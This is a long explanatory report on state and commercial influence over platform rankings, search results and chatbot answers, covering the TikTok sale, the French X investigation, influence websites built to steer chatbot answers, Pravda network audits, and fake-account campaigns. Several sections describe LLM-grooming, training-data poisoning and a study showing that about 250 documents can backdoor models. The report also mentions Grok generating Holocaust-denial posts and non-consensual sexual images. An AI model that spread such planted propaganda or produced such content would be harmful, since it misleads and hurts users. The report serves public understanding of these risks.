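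Researchers would need TikTok's internal records to tell whether the platform demoted content or the audience lost interest, so Guinaudeau and his colleagues want platforms to give researchers better access. They also warn that false accusations do harm, because a company has less reason not to favour the government if people will accuse it of doing so anyway.

### ByteDance's remaining role

The argument about China continued after the sale because ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the joint venture. The 2024 law requires a sale that rules out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. Trump determined that the deal met this standard. Democratic Senator Markey (2026), who had opposed the law, wrote to the venture's president in May that the deal broke "the spirit, if not the letter" of the law.

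As safeguards, the venture promised to review ByteDance's source code and retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Markey cited a 2024 court declaration by a Justice Department official, who said that TikTok's code had two billion lines and that, by Oracle's estimate, a review would take three years. The official added that reviewers couldn't tell from the code whether a feature would serve commercial or malicious ends. Updates make review even harder. Markey gave the example of a harmful change in an urgent security patch, which would force the venture to choose between releasing the patch quickly and checking it properly.

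Retraining changes what a model has learned about users' reactions, but it may not change the filters and demotion rules that operate before and after the model. Markey complained that the venture had not said which parts of the system it would retrain.

Investors in competing companies have challenged the deal in court. On 30 March, they asked to add to the case an anonymous former TikTok employee who says he has detailed knowledge of the company's continuing ties to ByteDance (Ballou, 2026, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*). The motion alleges that ByteDance is still able to push propaganda to Americans, which is not a claim that users have seen any. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case.

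The executive branch regards the matter as settled. In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture was independent of ByteDance and had revised the algorithm. The office relied for these facts on a letter from the venture's general counsel. On 10 August, Vought (2026) allowed TikTok back on government devices in *Rescission of M-23-13*. The decision shows how the administration reads the law, but it is not a technical audit of the feed.

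### The Paris investigation of X

The French case against X began as a complaint about ranking and later became much broader. On 12 January 2025, Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, complained to the authorities about recent changes to X's algorithm, a narrower range of voices on the platform and Elon Musk's personal interventions in running it. A cybersecurity director in the French civil service also complained, saying that a major change to the algorithm had led to a surge of hateful content and was meant to skew French democratic debate (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

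In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into, among other things, the alleged manipulation of X's algorithm for foreign interference. X denied all the allegations, calling Bothorel's accusations "completely false" and the investigation politically motivated, and refused to comply with the authorities' demands. According to X, the authorities wanted access to its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and planned to have both examined by researchers it considered biased.

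The later allegations concern Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X. Prosecutors expanded the case in November 2025 after Grok produced posts in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In January 2026 they extended it to cover sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated without their consent. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. The company called the search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack". Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April.

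On 7 May the prosecutor announced that investigating judges had taken over the case. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutor wanted the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France, formal investigation is a status given to suspects well before any trial.

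Of the nine charges on the prosecutor's list, only one still seems to cover the algorithm allegation: "falsification of the operation of an automated data processing system" by an organised group. Most concern other matters, such as child sexual abuse images, deepfakes, Holocaust denial and the handling of personal data, and none mentions foreign interference. The falsification offence comes from French law on computer intrusion, so prosecutors may have to persuade the judges that a company can falsify a system that it owns and is normally free to change.

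The case's allegations about Grok rest on output that many people saw, but the evidence about ranking is not public. X has published much of its code, but nobody can tell from the 2026 releases what the system was doing in January 2025. Even if it were proved that Musk changed the ranking to favour his own politics, that would not establish that a government was behind it. He joined the Trump administration only after Bothorel had complained.

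*Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that by late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a book. In October, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders and of exploiting X's power to amplify political content (AFP, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). But Musk has 241.5 million followers and can reach a vast audience under his own name without altering the ranking, so the reach of his posts is weak evidence that he altered it.

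### When does a request become coercion?

In the United States, officials may criticise a platform and ask it to demote or remove posts, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten it into doing so. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The court restated the test in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), under which officials violate the First Amendment if someone could reasonably understand their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech.

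To decide whether an official's message to a company is lawful, courts consider its tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences and whether the company felt threatened. A polite email from the company's regulator may be unlawful, even where an angry one from an official with no authority over the company might be lawful.

*Murthy v. Missouri* tested this line on social media. Missouri, Louisiana and several users sued the Biden administration in 2022 over its contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. The court record contains direct evidence about ranking. In April 2021, White House official Rob Flaherty pressed Facebook about a video in which television host Tucker Carlson questioned vaccines. Facebook replied that the video didn't break its rules, but that the company had demoted it by 50% while fact-checkers reviewed it. That July, President Biden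 said platforms were "killing people", and the White House said it was reviewing the law that shields them from liability for users' posts.

A district judge found that officials had probably coerced the platforms and in 2023 issued a broad injunction against such contacts. An appeals court narrowed the injunction but agreed with the judge about several agencies. In June 2024, the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the injunction because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an injunction, they had to show that a platform was likely to restrict one of them soon because of an official's actions. The majority noted that platforms had started restricting such posts before many of the contacts and often used their own judgment. The Court did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that one plaintiff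 had standing and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, supported parts of both versions of events in an August 2024 letter to Congress. He wrote that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months, but that the decisions to remove content were Meta's own.

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026, so no court has made a final finding on what the Biden administration did. Under the settlement, for ten years the Surgeon General and two federal agencies may not threaten platforms with penalties to make them suppress the plaintiffs' lawful posts.

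Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office, but his officials now face similar accusations. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. Officials said the app endangered agents. Its developer sued that December, arguing that the government had coerced Apple. The link between the government's demand and the company's action is clearer here than in most of the *Murthy* record, because Bondi announced it herself. But the removal of an app is not evidence that the administration has changed how any platform ranks posts.

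### The charge against the European Commission

The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee accuses the European Commission of similar pressure. Its staff reports, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and a second part (February 2026), draw on documents subpoenaed from technology companies. They allege that the Commission used private meetings, supposedly voluntary codes and later the EU's Digital Services Act to make platforms tighten their rules on lawful political speech, including around elections such as Romania's. The committee argues that Americans' posts also reached fewer people as a result, because platforms often apply one set of rules everywhere. It cites a 2025 Commission workshop in which an exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

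The Commission called the allegations nonsense. It says the act applies only in the EU, requires platforms to respect freedom of expression and does not define what speech is illegal.

The documents are useful evidence of what Commission officials asked for, though a partisan committee selected them. They are weaker evidence that the requests caused particular changes, because platforms also restrict content to please advertisers and users, which is also why the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed. But the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so companies have good reason to take even its informal requests seriously.

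The Commission's €120 million fine against X has become part of the same dispute. The US government has asked to support X's appeal in the European courts, according to *L'administration Trump veut défendre le réseau social X devant la justice européenne* (Rakt, 2026). But the Commission imposed the fine over X's paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over how X ranks posts.

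## How do governments buy visibility in search results, feeds and chatbot answers?

A government with no power over a platform can still spend money to be seen. It could pay the company to rank its material higher, or it could pay someone else to make material that does well under the existing rules. Public evidence of the first is scarce. In the best-documented cases, governments bought advertisements, paid influencers or hired specialists to build websites, and nothing suggests that the platforms changed their ranking rules in return. (Some governments also buy fake likes and followers from vendors.)

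Much of the evidence concerns Israel because its agents have registered under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. The law requires people who try to influence Americans on behalf of a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Israel's campaign is therefore easier to study than those of states whose agents don't register, but Israel doesn't necessarily spend more.

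### Advertising and influencers

Advertising is the only thing governments routinely pay platforms for, and the money buys ad space rather than a change in the ranking rules.

Between October and December 2025, Havas Media Germany, part of an international advertising group, paid the American firm Targeted Communications Global $9.89 million for work on Israel's behalf. In its filings, the American firm disclosed a social media campaign called "Freedom Not Terror". The campaign's 30-second video had 28.1 million views on YouTube by late August 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). The video was unlisted, which kept it out of YouTube's search results, and the campaign's TikTok account had 425 followers, so advertising almost certainly supplied most of the views. The campaign's website carried the line "Paid for by LAPAM", the name of Israel's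 government advertising agency, which few Americans would recognise.

If the whole sum had been spent on that video, each view would have cost about 35 cents. The real cost was probably lower, since the money may have paid for other work too.

Paid influencers are harder for an audience to spot. A sponsored post appears in the feed as an ordinary post, and the influencer's real followers react to it, so the ranking system treats it like any other. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US foreign policy, estimated that Israel paid about $7,000 per post. The political strategist Brad Parscale later built a paid influencer network to shore up support for Israel, according to a Time investigation summarised in Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026).

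### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for much of the race, also runs Clock Tower X, the main firm in Israel's attempt to influence chatbots. Israel hired the firm through Havas in August 2025, for the stated purpose of running a nationwide US campaign against antisemitism.

Havas agreed to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, $6 million in all. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reported that, in return, the firm it hired was to make at least 100 original pieces of content a month and 5,000 variants of them, mostly for young people. The firm also promised 50 million impressions a month. An impression is one display of an item on someone's screen, whether or not the person pays attention to it.

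The contract specified paid impressions at an average cost of less than $2 per thousand, so the target of 50 million would cost less than $100,000, a small part of the monthly fee. The firm could meet the target by buying advertisements, without changing how any platform ranked Israel's material.

Two other clauses deal with ranking more directly. The firm would use MarketBrew AI, software that models how search engines treat pages, to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives". It would also create websites to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the family of language models behind ChatGPT. Reporters took the phrase to mean influencing how chatbots describe a subject, and Parscale confirmed that aim in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*.

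The value of the contract then rose sharply:

- A filing of 26 December 2025 increased it from $6 million to $9 million, according to Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. The extra $3 million was an advertising budget.
- By 3 March 2026, Havas had paid $15 million in six instalments.
- In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an agreement for seven more monthly payments of $4.5 million, covering April to October. These come to $31.5 million.

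The last two figures add up to $46.5 million, which news reports give as the value of the contract. The June agreement labels every payment "Digital Advertising" and doesn't mention chatbots, so it is misleading to describe the whole sum as money for influencing chatbots, as some reports do. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) found in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* that Clock Tower X passed $13 million of the first $15 million to other firms. The recipients included SparkFire, which ran a mass-texting campaign, and a subsidiary of Salem Media Group, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is also an executive. Salem's subsidiary received over $500,000 for advertisements. The websites probably accounted for a small share of the total, but nobody outside the campaign has been able to determine how much.

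The filings are good evidence of who paid, how much they paid and what the firm promised, because Parscale signed them under penalty of perjury. However, Havas's American subsidiary ended its own registration in October 2025, a week after the German company first paid Clock Tower X. The German company does not have to file, so the public can see individual contractors' accounts but no budget for the whole campaign. No one has reported finding any measurement of search rankings or chatbot answers in the filings.

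### The websites and their labels

Clock Tower X had launched the first sites by the end of 2025 and added others in 2026. Reporters have counted between seven and eleven, depending on the date and on what they included. Each site has its own theme. Paxpoint presents Israel as a country that seeks peace, Allyvia promotes its military alliance with the United States, and FactSignal looks like a fact-checking service. Shaw (2026) reports in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, the network published articles saying that Iranians had celebrated the strikes.

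Most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the opening of a Drop Site News investigation republished as the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). They were intended for software, not people. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. The team found that the platform favoured well-organised pages with solid sources and a factual tone. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but they can make a page more likely to turn up when the system looks for information.

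The sites disclose their sponsor. Copies of articles that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May carry a notice that the firm distributes them for the State of Israel and that more information is available from the Justice Department. Strictly speaking, this makes the sites open persuasion. But the notice is in small print on a site such as Cognitura, which calls itself a "research and education platform", and someone who reads only a chatbot's answer may never see it.

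A second Israeli project concealed more. On 6 August 2026, a site in the name of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports on Israel and the Palestinians. The institute has no address or named staff, and The Guardian found no sign that it exists as a legal entity. Piro, a New York production company with $1 million in contracts from Havas, created the site. In nine days, the site published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words. All but one of the headlines opened with a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is carrying out a genocide in Gaza.

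Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) noted a small disclaimer at the bottom of the institute's site. But the institute had originally said on its funding page that it had no external funding. The institute later changed the page and said the statement had been true at the time. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg said the firm's job was to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation. Israel's foreign ministry denies that the state conducts influence operations in the United States.

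Other democracies have also paid for sites that look like independent news outlets. Lawfare describes several with links to the Pentagon, including a Russian-language site with anti-Kremlin coverage and a site for Latin America that is now offline.

### Did the chatbots' answers change?

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but declined to provide data. Axios ran a ChatGPT search about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the answer did not cite any of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network.

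In July 2026, Drop Site found that two other chatbots, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, did cite the network. When Drop Site asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel was good for the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source, according to Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train "AI" Chatbots*.

So the sites can get into answers on at least some chatbots, but this doesn't show that they changed any answers. Perplexity might have said yes without Allyvia, and the question was about the subject Allyvia exists to promote. A convincing test would ask the same chatbot many ordinary questions, first with the sites available and then with them blocked, and compare the answers. None of the published tests did this.

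Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was distributing material for Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot didn't. Perplexity told Drop Site that it provides links so people can read the original and draw their own conclusions, as Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) reported.

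The Hanover reports appeared in chatbot answers within weeks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* lists tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited them in reply to neutral questions. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for the institute's new research, the chatbot linked to four reports but also warned of "significant controversy" over who was funding them, because it had found press coverage of the institute. Before that coverage, almost all the available information about the institute came from the institute itself.

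### Search results on subjects with few good sources

The same weakness affects ordinary search. A search engine can only rank pages that exist. If a thousand good pages answer a query, a new site has to beat nearly all of them to reach the first ten results. If only three good pages exist, the other seven places are open to anything else that matches the query. Researchers call such a gap a data void.

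A state can fill a void by publishing constantly on a subject that few others cover, or by popularising a phrase that only its own outlets use. Search optimisation helps a page compete by matching its wording and structure to what people search for, but it matters much less when there is little competition.

Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Alliance for Securing Democracy recorded the results for 12 terms related to Xinjiang and COVID-19 every day for 120 days on Google, Bing and YouTube (*Winning the Web*, 2022). At least one Chinese state outlet was in the top ten results for "Xinjiang" on 88% of days in news searches and 98% of days on YouTube. State outlets did especially well on terms from conspiracy theories, such as "Fort Detrick", the American army laboratory that Chinese officials had suggested as a source of the virus.

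These results don't show that China paid a search company or used any special technique. Much the same ranking could arise without manipulation, because foreign reporters can hardly work in Xinjiang, Chinese state media publish about it constantly, and news searches favour recent articles. Search engines have also changed since 2022, so the percentages don't reflect what people see now.

### The Pravda network and the chatbot audits

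The Pravda network, which is unconnected with the old Soviet newspaper, is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) argues that such propaganda reaches chatbots through gaps in online information. Audits differ on how often this happens.

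NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran the best-known test in early 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 falsehoods that the network had spread. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Trump's platform had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten said he had banned it, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), and one cited three articles from a Pravda site. Across all its questions, NewsGuard found that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time.

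Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues at the universities of Manchester and Bern got much lower figures from four chatbots: 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed these references to data voids rather than successful manipulation of the models. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) also reports this conclusion.

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) describes a newer test, published for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan, ending every question with "Cite your sources."

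| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Built around 15 falsehoods from the network | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Grok, Copilot and Gemini | 33% of answers repeated the falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Russian disinformation claims | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 5% repeated disinformation, 8% referred to Pravda sites |
| Siskind | About 20 neutral questions on Ukraine | ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 | Pravda or the state agency TASS cited for 20% of questions |

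NewsGuard's 33% and Siskind's 20% measure different things. NewsGuard looked for false statements in answers to questions on subjects it chose because the network had spread lies about them, so its figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get Russian propaganda. Siskind counted citations, and an answer can cite a source without adopting its view. The 20% also comes from a small number of answers, since the study put about 20 neutral questions on Ukraine to three chatbots.

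Siskind's headline figure, that 57% of all answers cited "state-aligned propaganda", needs even more caution because Siskind counts Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, as propaganda. Al Jazeera appeared 52% of the time, so the figure mostly reflects that classification. Many people would classify the channel differently, even if they accept that Qatar influences it.

The data-void explanation fits NewsGuard's results well. Before the story of the Truth Social ban began to spread, nobody had a reason to write that no such ban existed, so a chatbot that searched for it might find mainly the sites repeating it. But a data void and deliberate manipulation can both be at work, because an operator who invents a story creates the void and fills it at the same time.

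Chatbots can cite Pravda even on subjects with no shortage of sources. Hundreds of outlets cover casualties in Ukraine, but when Siskind's team asked for the latest figures, Claude cited Pravda. The first 100 Google results for the same question contained no Pravda page. Siskind blames access, because many newspapers have paywalls and 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles, while state media and Pravda are free to read. A chatbot may therefore find few sources on a subject where readers with a few subscriptions would find many.

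These audits are already old, because companies replace their models every few months. The tests of the Israeli sites in July and August 2026 are newer, but journalists ran only a handful of queries and did not produce a comparable error rate.

### From web archives into training data

In all these tests, the chatbot could look up pages while composing its answer. If those pages contain propaganda, the company that runs the chatbot can block the site. Propaganda that a model learned in training is harder to deal with, because the model may repeat it without giving any source.

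Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives about two billion web pages at a time, supplies training data to many AI developers. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in its archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The Guardian counted 294 appearances of seven Clock Tower X sites in the July 2026 index. The Hanover Institute had started publishing too late to be included.

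Developers remove duplicates and filter out pages they consider poor, so a page in the archive may not be used to train a model. Counts of archived pages therefore aren't enough to support Responsible Statecraft's claim that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on data from Parscale's sites.

DFRLab tried to test whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from Meta, had memorized Russian articles stored in the web archive Common Crawl. The researchers gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether it could continue word for word. It reproduced almost exactly an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian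 operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

Chance and web design also made a difference. Sites run by Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese public relations firms, loaded their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites didn't use the script, and the model could recite one from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq war.

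The test could not settle the question for Pravda because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab predicts that so much propaganda will skew future models, but a model that has memorised a text may not repeat its view when a user asks about the subject.

DFRLab and Drop Site both cite an experiment by Anthropic and British researchers in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested. The experiment planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when someone types a hidden trigger phrase. Changing a model's ordinary answers about Gaza or Ukraine is harder, because users' questions contain no trigger phrase and the training data includes a vast number of other pages on the subject.

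## How do networks of fake accounts push content up or down?

Fake accounts let a state influence a ranking without the platform's help, and often without its knowledge. They can inflate the engagement on a post, make a topic trend artificially, bury search results under irrelevant posts, or trick the platform into penalising someone else. Investigators have documented all four, but in several cases have not established whether a state was behind the accounts.

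### Inflated engagement in Romania's 2024 election

A few days before the first round of Romania's presidential election, a poll by AtlasIntel gave Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian nationalist with no party, 6.2% of the vote. On 24 November 2024 he came first with almost 23%.

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about a campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. According to *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024), the documents described about 25,000 accounts that had become much more active two weeks before the vote. Each used its own internet address, which made it harder for TikTok to recognise them as a group. The documents also mentioned 797 accounts that were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November.

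The Constitutional Court had already validated the first-round result, but it annulled the round on 6 December, two days before the run-off. It cited breaches of campaign transparency and financing rules. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court did not rule on whether the TikTok campaign had changed anyone's vote.

TikTok (2024) revised its own findings several times over the following month:

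- On 6 December it said that it had found only one network focused on Georgescu, with 78 accounts run from Romania.
- On 17 December it reported a network of 4,453 accounts run from Turkey. They promoted AUR, a far-right party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu.
- On 7 January 2025 it said that it had banned another 22,764 accounts from the Turkish network, which brought the total to 27,217.

These accounts posted comments, not videos, and had about three followers each. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a company that sells fake engagement to post the comments, but it did not know who.

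The accounts TikTok found may not be the 25,000 that the intelligence services described, although the totals are similar. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that prosecutors describe two networks. One had more than 20,000 accounts, which posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu from computers with Turkish internet addresses. The other had 25,000 accounts and became highly active two weeks before the election. TikTok's description fits the first network better. If that is the one it removed, TikTok has not publicly confirmed the network that the intelligence services described.

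An account with three followers reaches almost nobody directly. Comments from such accounts may still have raised the ranking of the videos they appeared under, and they made Georgescu look more popular to anyone who read them. But as Šlerka points out, neither the court nor the intelligence services explained how the fake accounts had affected TikTok's algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness tested the "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over his run-off opponent, Elena Lasconi. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) treats the cause of this difference as an open question, because ordinary users' behaviour could also have produced it.

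Georgescu had real supporters as well. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) traced part of his surge to a network of Telegram channels. Organisers there gave volunteers material to post and told them to personalise it first, which made TikTok less likely to treat the posts as spam. By the end of November, the main hashtags associated with him had 1.4 billion views. They gained another 1.7 billion between 6 December and 27 January, while TikTok was removing the Turkish network. The annulment made him famous, so many of the later views probably came from curious people, but they show how much attention he could attract without the Turkish accounts.

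### Did Russia direct the Romanian campaign?

The Record reported on the intelligence documents' assessment that state-sponsored interference had put Georgescu in first place. The court's ruling referred to "state actors", whom other Romanian authorities identified as Russia, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*.

By May 2025, nobody had proved that Russia directed the campaign, and the public evidence for it is circumstantial. The intelligence services said that the campaign resembled "Brother by Brother", a Russian campaign in Ukraine that also used influencers with small followings. Leaked documents from the investigation show that whoever created the Turkish network registered the accounts through a Russian email service, with addresses that began with "ushakov" or "aleksandrov". But other campaigners can copy a Russian method,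 and a commercial seller of fake accounts might use a Russian email service because it allows bulk registration.

The money investigators traced led to people in Romania. Prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer involved in cryptocurrency, with 265 counts of bribing voters, and estimated that he paid about $879,000 through TikTok's gift system. They also linked his campaign to a website that sells likes and followers. Journalists at the Czech outlet Investigace paid the site less than €3 and got a thousand likes on a cat video within minutes. At such prices, the size of a network is weak evidence of whether a state paid for it.

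Another part of the promotion apparently began as a campaign for a rival party. Romania's tax authority and the news site Snoop found that an agency had commissioned the campaign for the National Liberal Party through FameUp, a platform that connects brands with influencers. About 130 influencers took part. The agreed hashtag meant "balance and seriousness", but the influencers posted one that meant "balance and verticality", and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu appeared under their posts. The agency said somebody must have changed the hashtag on FameUp, and it filed a criminal complaint. FameUp denied promoting any candidate.

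*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), the second of the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff reports on the European Commission, disputes the attribution to Russia. It quotes a submission of 7 December 2024 in which TikTok told the Commission it had found no evidence of a 25,000-account network associated with Georgescu's campaign. TikTok had also repeatedly told the authorities that it lacked evidence of a Russian operation.

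The documents are good evidence of what TikTok knew in early December. However, the submissions the committee quotes date from before TikTok disclosed the Turkish network, and the committee's description of the election leaves out the 27,217 accounts. The committee also says another Romanian party funded the alleged Russian campaign. But the tax authority's finding concerned the influencers and doesn't explain who paid for the fake comments. The committee still has a point on the central question, since TikTok's later findings did not identify Russia either.

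Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that Russian interference was part of a broad campaign that went beyond any single platform (Ernst, 2026, *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*). He may be right, but his reply doesn't establish who ran these accounts.

The committee's documents also show that Romanian authorities themselves tried to suppress political content. They asked TikTok to remove a post because it was disrespectful to the governing PSD party, and after the first round they told it to remove all material containing Georgescu's image. TikTok refused to take down private citizens' posts supporting him.

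The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is investigating whether the company properly managed the risk that coordinated accounts would exploit its recommendation system, and how the company enforced its ban on political advertising. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). In October 2026 it was still asking TikTok for evidence and could still impose a fine, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

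The Commission has not yet reached a finding on the election. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed broke EU law, but that separate decision concerns "rabbit holes" of content that may harm users' mental health, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Romania held a new vote in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from running, and Dan won with 53.6%, according to Radu in *Which urgent tech lessons must the EU take from Romania’s election?*.

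### Manufactured trends in Turkey

Twitter's list of trending topics was easy to manipulate because the software that refreshed it every five minutes used recent tweets without checking whether they still existed. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found that operators in Turkey had been exploiting this flaw since 2015.

In a typical attack, many accounts tweeted the same phrase within a few minutes. They added random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which was enough to get past the spam filters. They then deleted the tweets, so other users never saw them and could not report them, but the phrase still appeared in the trending list. Anyone who clicked on the trend found an empty page, so the operators could add new posts and have them appear first.

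Deleting the tweets also let operators use accounts that belonged to real people, who might otherwise have noticed strange posts on their profiles. The researchers signed up a test account for a scheme that offered free followers in exchange for login details. Over six months, the operators posted 563 tweets from the account and quickly deleted them.

Elmas and colleagues used an archive that held 1% of all tweets and recorded when users deleted them. They identified 182 fake trends by hand, then trained a classifier to find others with the same pattern. The classifier found more than 19,000, promoted by at least 108,000 accounts. Fake trends made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. Because the archive was only a 1% sample, it probably missed smaller attacks.

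Some of these trends never attracted real users. A hashtag advertising a café in the city of Samsun drew only the coordinated tweets and deletions. But after an attack made a slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, an opposition candidate for mayor of Istanbul, trend, popular users took it up and the wider public noticed. A hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" also spread widely, partly because it caused outrage. In these two cases, the fake accounts only had to get the phrase onto the trending list for real users to spread it further.

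The evidence that a state used this method is weak. Companies sold fake trends openly, and the political trends did not all favour the government. In 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it linked to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) identified 77 of them, about 1%, that had tweeted the random word lists. Those 77 accounts may have belonged to a vendor that worked for several clients.

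Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the flaw in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021, according to an updated version of the paper.

### Buried search results on X

In November 2022, after an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, protests against China's COVID restrictions spread to other cities. Twitter users who searched for those cities' names in Chinese found pages of escort ads. At one point, suspected spam made up more than 95% of the "Latest" results for "Beijing", according to an analysis cited in Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*.

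The "Latest" tab puts the newest posts first, so the spam did not need likes or replies to appear at the top. Accounts that posted steadily all day could push a protester's video down the page within minutes. The video remained online, but users who searched for the city were unlikely to scroll far enough to find it.

Many people suspected the Chinese government. Michigan Public reported at the time that the government was known to drown out unwelcome material with irrelevant posts. Mengyu Dong, a researcher at Stanford University, said that similar advertisements had existed for years but had become far more frequent that weekend, and that many came from long-dormant accounts.

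In early 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, endorsed this suspicion, writing that China flooded search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest" to stop citizens from finding real-time information. Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest* also quotes his claim that China had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. The alleged pool would be roughly thirty to sixty times as large as the Chinese network that Twitter disclosed in 2020, which had about 174,000 accounts.

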